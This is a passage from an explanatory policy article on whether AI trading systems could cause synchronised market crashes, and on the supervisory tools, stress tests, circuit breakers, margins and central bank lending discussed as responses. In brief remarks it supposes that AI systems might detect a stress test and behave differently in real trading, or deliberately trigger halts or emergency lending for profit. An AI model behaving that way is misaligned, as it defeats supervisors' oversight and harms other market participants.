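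Suppose a supervisor does have a list of 50 AI-based funds, and calculates each fund's net purchases in every minute of a year, which has about 97,500 minutes of trading. In a calm minute, each fund's net order has a standard deviation of $2 million. Its variance is therefore 4, counting in millions of dollars, and the 50 variances add up to 200. The supervisor then adds the 50 orders together and finds that the total has a standard deviation of $17 million, or a variance of 289. If the funds traded independently, it would be 200. Rearranging the earlier formula for total order flow gives the average correlation:

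r = (variance of the total ÷ sum of the separate variances − 1) ÷ (N − 1) = (289 ÷ 200 − 1) ÷ 49 ≈ 0.01.

Suppose the year included one very bad hour, in which each fund's orders had a standard deviation of $6 million and the funds' combined order had a standard deviation of $170 million. The individual variances add up to 1,800 and the variance of the combined order is 28,900, so r is about 0.31. The combined order was typically ten times its usual size. If the funds' orders had grown but stayed as independent as before, it would have been only three times as large as usual.

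A supervisor who calculated r for the whole year would get only about 0.01, because the bad hour makes up 60 of the 97,500 minutes. If all 50 funds had a rule to sell after a 5% fall, but prices never fell that far that year, the records would contain no trace of the rule.

The usual way of calculating a correlation can also hide synchronised selling, because it measures each order against the average for the period. If every fund sold exactly $5 million in every minute of the bad hour, no order would differ from that hour's average, and the calculation would show no common movement. The supervisor should instead measure orders against their normal level, which is close to zero.

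A supervisor could get more evidence from smaller shocks by calculating r for the few minutes after each interest-rate decision or inflation report, and after the false tariff headline of April 2025. It should do the same for funds that don't use AI, since a high correlation in both groups would suggest that AI was not the cause. These results would still reveal little about a larger shock that triggered risk limits for the first time.

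The records are also split among different institutions. In 2010 one American regulator oversaw the futures market where the selling began, and another oversaw the stock market to which it spread. Their staffs took almost five months to publish a joint report on what happened. Many bonds and currencies trade outside exchanges, where a complete record of orders is harder to assemble.

### Finding out who depends on which model

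Financial firms know which models they rent, and AI suppliers know who their customers are, but neither can see the whole market. A supervisor would need to know which version of a model each firm uses, what the firm uses it for and how much money depends on the model's output.

Authorities collect some information about financial firms' technology suppliers and use of AI. The joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asks British firms about their suppliers and how much freedom they give AI agents. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. European regulators used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. A register could show that 50 funds pay the same AI company, but not that 40 of them use its model to translate documents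 and ten use it to trade.

These efforts are mainly about outages and cyberattacks. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. A study published with the review found that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Britain also has a regime for critical suppliers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into it by the end of the year.

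Adrian wants minimum resilience standards for key providers, but these could create a short list of approved suppliers, which he warns would make firms more alike. A supervisor could reduce this danger by letting any supplier apply for inspection and by making clear that a supplier's reliability does not guarantee that its model interprets the news correctly.

### Stress tests in which firms affect each other

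In a conventional stress test, the authorities choose how far prices fall and each firm works out its losses. Suppose they tell 40 funds to assume a 3% fall, and each fund replies that it would sell $50 million of shares. Those $2 billion of sales might push prices down by another 2%. The funds would then face a fall of 5% instead of the 3% they planned for, and some of them would sell more.

To capture this, the authorities must add up the answers, estimate the new price and ask again. The Bank of England does something similar in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which covers banks, insurers and funds together. The Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI for its next exercise but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value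 of AI companies, the other danger the IMF warned about in October.

The Bank will also add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, but that test concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

The official project closest to Adrian's request is a simulation that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's outline, *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. The researchers plan to look for what makes the agents' trades correlated, examine whether the agents amplify stress, test ways of changing their behaviour, and compare them with programs that follow simple rules. The comparison is important because such programs have sold together before.

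Brunnermeier thinks such simulations are useful for exploring scenarios, but warns that the results may change with a new model version or different instructions. A more realistic test would send invented news to the systems firms use, all at the same time, and match their orders on a simulated exchange. Firms would have to supply working copies of their most valuable software. Even then, a system that could detect the test might behave differently in real trading, so a good result would offer only limited reassurance.

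### What authorities had done by December 2026

Current rules cover algorithms, brokers and technology suppliers in general. Most official work on AI agents consists of research, consultations and speeches.

| Authority | Rules in force | Research and plans | Ideas and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | Controls on firms' algorithmic trading | Project Logos, the joint survey, a study of AI agents | Kill switches for trading |
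| EU and ECB | Controls on algorithmic trading, halts by exchanges, registers of suppliers | ECB studies of AI adoption | New rules if existing ones prove inadequate |
| American regulators | Market-wide and single-share halts, brokers' risk controls | Federal Reserve research on AI agents | Barr's November speech |
| Financial Stability Board | None, since it cannot make binding rules | Twelve recommended practices for firms | Reports on AI and financial stability |

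The Bank of England has gone furthest in saying that existing rules may not be enough. Breeden said in her June speech that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was still studying kill switches. In November the Financial Policy Committee called for safeguards to develop as firms give AI systems more authority.

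The ECB has been more cautious. In May 2024 it called for close monitoring and said new rules might be worth considering if market failures emerged that existing rules could not handle, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024).

The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules in 2023 on how brokers and advisers use predictive technology, then withdrew them in 2025. The rules mainly concerned conflicts of interest, so they would have done little to prevent synchronised selling.

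The Financial Stability Board published its 12 practices for consultation in June 2026, with comments due by 22 July, according to the FSB. It planned to issue a final version for the G20 group of large economies later in the year, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. According to the law firm Skadden's guide, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices do not create new international standards but are likely to influence supervisors. They cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling, but a firm could do well on all of these and still sell at the same time as its competitors.

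### Halting the whole market or a single share

American exchanges stop all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies. These circuit breakers interrupt the cycle in which falling prices lead to more selling, and give buyers time to check the news and find cash.

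Regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger one because the Dow fell by about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold at the time. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%, but smaller flash crashes, such as the 1% fall after a false report about the White House in 2013, still don't reach it.

They also added limits on single shares. For most large American companies, a share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If orders stay stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These limits prevent trades at absurd prices when bids disappear. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in 2010, but under this rule they would have reached the first limit at about $38.

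The limits move with the average price, so they are less useful against a steady decline. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could fall by 26% in half an hour without reaching the limit. If enough other shares fell the same way, the market-wide halt would apply.

Halting many shares separately can also distort the prices of ETFs. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed almost 1,300 such halts, many of them in ETFs. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they can't do this well when some of those shares aren't trading. Several ETFs fell much further than their holdings did.

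### Whether halts calm sellers or hurry them

The best-known success of a trading halt is the five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010, although the correction of delayed data may also have helped. In March 2020, when the pandemic struck, American share trading was halted on four days after the market fell 7%, and the fall never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group concluded that these halts had calmed the market, but the exchanges had set it up to review their own rule.

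Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and a fund must raise cash by the end of the day. The fund might prefer to sell gradually, but a halt could stop it from selling in time. If many funds rush to sell for fear of a halt, their selling causes one. Some traders sold for this reason in the 1987 crash.

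China had a similar problem in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, in its first week. In the United States, a 350-point fall in the Dow on 27 October 1997 triggered a half-hour halt. After the halt, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market early.

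These cases don't prove that the halts made the falls worse, because trading stops only on days when prices are already falling fast. But *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, uses a mathematical model to show that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. The distance between thresholds may also matter. After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, while in the United States it takes a further six to trigger the second short pause.

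AI could strengthen the magnet effect. An AI system that learned how traders behave near a threshold could sell at 6%, before the funds that usually sell at 6.5%. Systems that learned from one another's trades might then sell even earlier. Brunnermeier adds that AI traders might trigger halts deliberately to freeze out competitors, or prepare to profit when trading resumes.

### Margin requirements and central bank lending

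Margin is the cash that a trader must put up to hold a position worth much more. It keeps falling prices from leading to forced sales, but only if it is high enough before a crash. A fund with $10 million in cash and a 5% margin requirement can hold $200 million of futures. If the clearing house, which guarantees the trades, raises the requirement to 8% during a crash, the fund can hold only $125 million. It must find $6 million or sell $75 million of futures. If the requirement had been 8% all along, the fund would have held fewer futures from the start and would not have to sell any to meet the increase.

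The clearing house has good reason to raise margins when prices become more volatile, since it bears the loss if traders can't pay. Regulators can limit the damage by keeping margins higher in calm times, though this makes trading more expensive every day. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI may instead set margins too low, which would encourage firms to take on more risk just where the AI had underestimated it.

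Central bank lending helps firms that need cash but own good assets. A pension fund that can borrow against its government bonds doesn't have to sell them. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened a facility that lends against government bonds to pension funds, insurers and some related funds. The Bank decides when to activate it. Such lending can stop a sell-off that spreads over days or weeks, but it is unlikely to stop a ten-minute crash. It also doesn't help hedge funds that aren't eligible, or stop an AI system from selling because it predicts that prices will fall.

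### The IMF's remedy: adjust the existing brakes

In October 2024, IMF staff advised authorities and exchanges to review their circuit breakers and margin rules for a market in which AI can move prices quickly. They also wanted more information from funds and other investors outside the banking system. This remedy is the easiest to adopt because the institutions and much of the law already exist.

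The main objection to trading halts is that AI systems can learn the fixed rules that trigger them. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts contained high-frequency trading, but they think AI systems may anticipate a halt and shift their trading to other markets. A system that predicted a halt in New York share trading could sell futures or shares in another country first.

Supporters of trading halts can reply that a halt works even if no one understands why the systems are selling. Exchanges can also make the rules harder to exploit by coordinating halts across markets, as American exchanges do for shares and share index futures. Some exchanges already end their auctions at a random moment, so traders can't wait until the last instant to place or cancel an order.

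### Danielsson and Uthemann's remedy: give authorities their own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to have AI that can communicate directly with firms' systems. Supervisors could use it to question those systems much as the Bank of England questions firms in its exercise, but with many more rounds in much less time. The authorities could also use the connection to test whether a proposed intervention would calm the market or cause a rush.

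A firm might gain by making its system seem less likely to sell than it is, because the supervisor would pay it less attention and competitors would not learn when it planned to sell. Honest answers could also be wrong, because a system may behave differently when it responds to what others actually do. A supervisor could check earlier answers against trading records each time the market fell, and investigate firms whose systems had sold much more than predicted. But that check would depend mostly on small falls, as the estimate of r did.

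Public bodies may also struggle to build such systems. Danielsson and Uthemann think partnerships with private companies are more likely than in-house systems. They also suggest federated learning, in which firms train a model on their own data and share only the trained settings, so no firm has to reveal its trades. If supervisors rented their AI from the suppliers that trading firms use, they might share the firms' blind spots.

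The other main proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to lend automatically when the market is in trouble. If a facility announced in advance will stop prices from falling by more than 10%, an AI system can't profit from a strategy that pays off only after a 15% fall, and a bank has less reason to run for fear that others will. An automatic facility would also act faster than a committee.

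The objection is that firms would take more risk if they knew that help would come. Brunnermeier's worry about investors who manoeuvre a central bank into helping them also applies here. He gives the best reply to the first objection, although he was not defending this proposal. Central banks can't credibly refuse to help in a severe crisis, as 2008 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed, so firms already expect to be rescued. A published rule could at least require good collateral and a high interest rate, but it would not remove the danger that AI systems learn to trigger the lending on purpose.

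### Brunnermeier's remedy: keep a market that people can run

Brunnermeier agrees that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but he calls both circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion in a market run by AI. A kill switch is useful for shutting down one faulty program, like Knight's, but shutting down many AI traders at once would also remove the market makers whose bids everyone else needs. Firms partway through a pair of offsetting trades might complete only the first and face demands for cash.

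He proposes dividing the market in advance. One venue would handle slow, simple orders and another the fast trading that AI dominates. If the fast venue failed, the authorities could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. People would keep trading there every day, so they would still know how to trade in an emergency.

Two smaller markets are usually less liquid than one large market, so investors would pay more to trade on ordinary days. Brunnermeier accepts this cost and compares the division to watertight compartments in a ship. A harder objection is that arbitrageurs would connect the venues. In 1987 and 2010 they spread selling from futures to shares. If they could do the same here, prices in the slow venue would soon follow those in the fast one. Otherwise, the same share might have two very different prices, leaving investors unsure which was right.

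A slow venue could still give its traders more time to decide, even if its prices eventually matched those on the automated market. For example, it could collect orders for several minutes and then trade them all at one price, so that traders gained nothing by being a millisecond faster. Keeping AI out would be more difficult, since a person can ask an LLM what to do and enter the order by hand. But keeping AI out matters less if the aim is a market that still works when the automated one is off.

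Brunnermeier also considers requiring human approval for large trades, but he recognizes the difficulty. If the threshold is high, AI systems can do a lot of damage without approval. If it is low, people will approve hundreds of trades a day without thinking about them. And when nobody can explain why a system wants to sell, the person approving the sale becomes liable for it without gaining real control.
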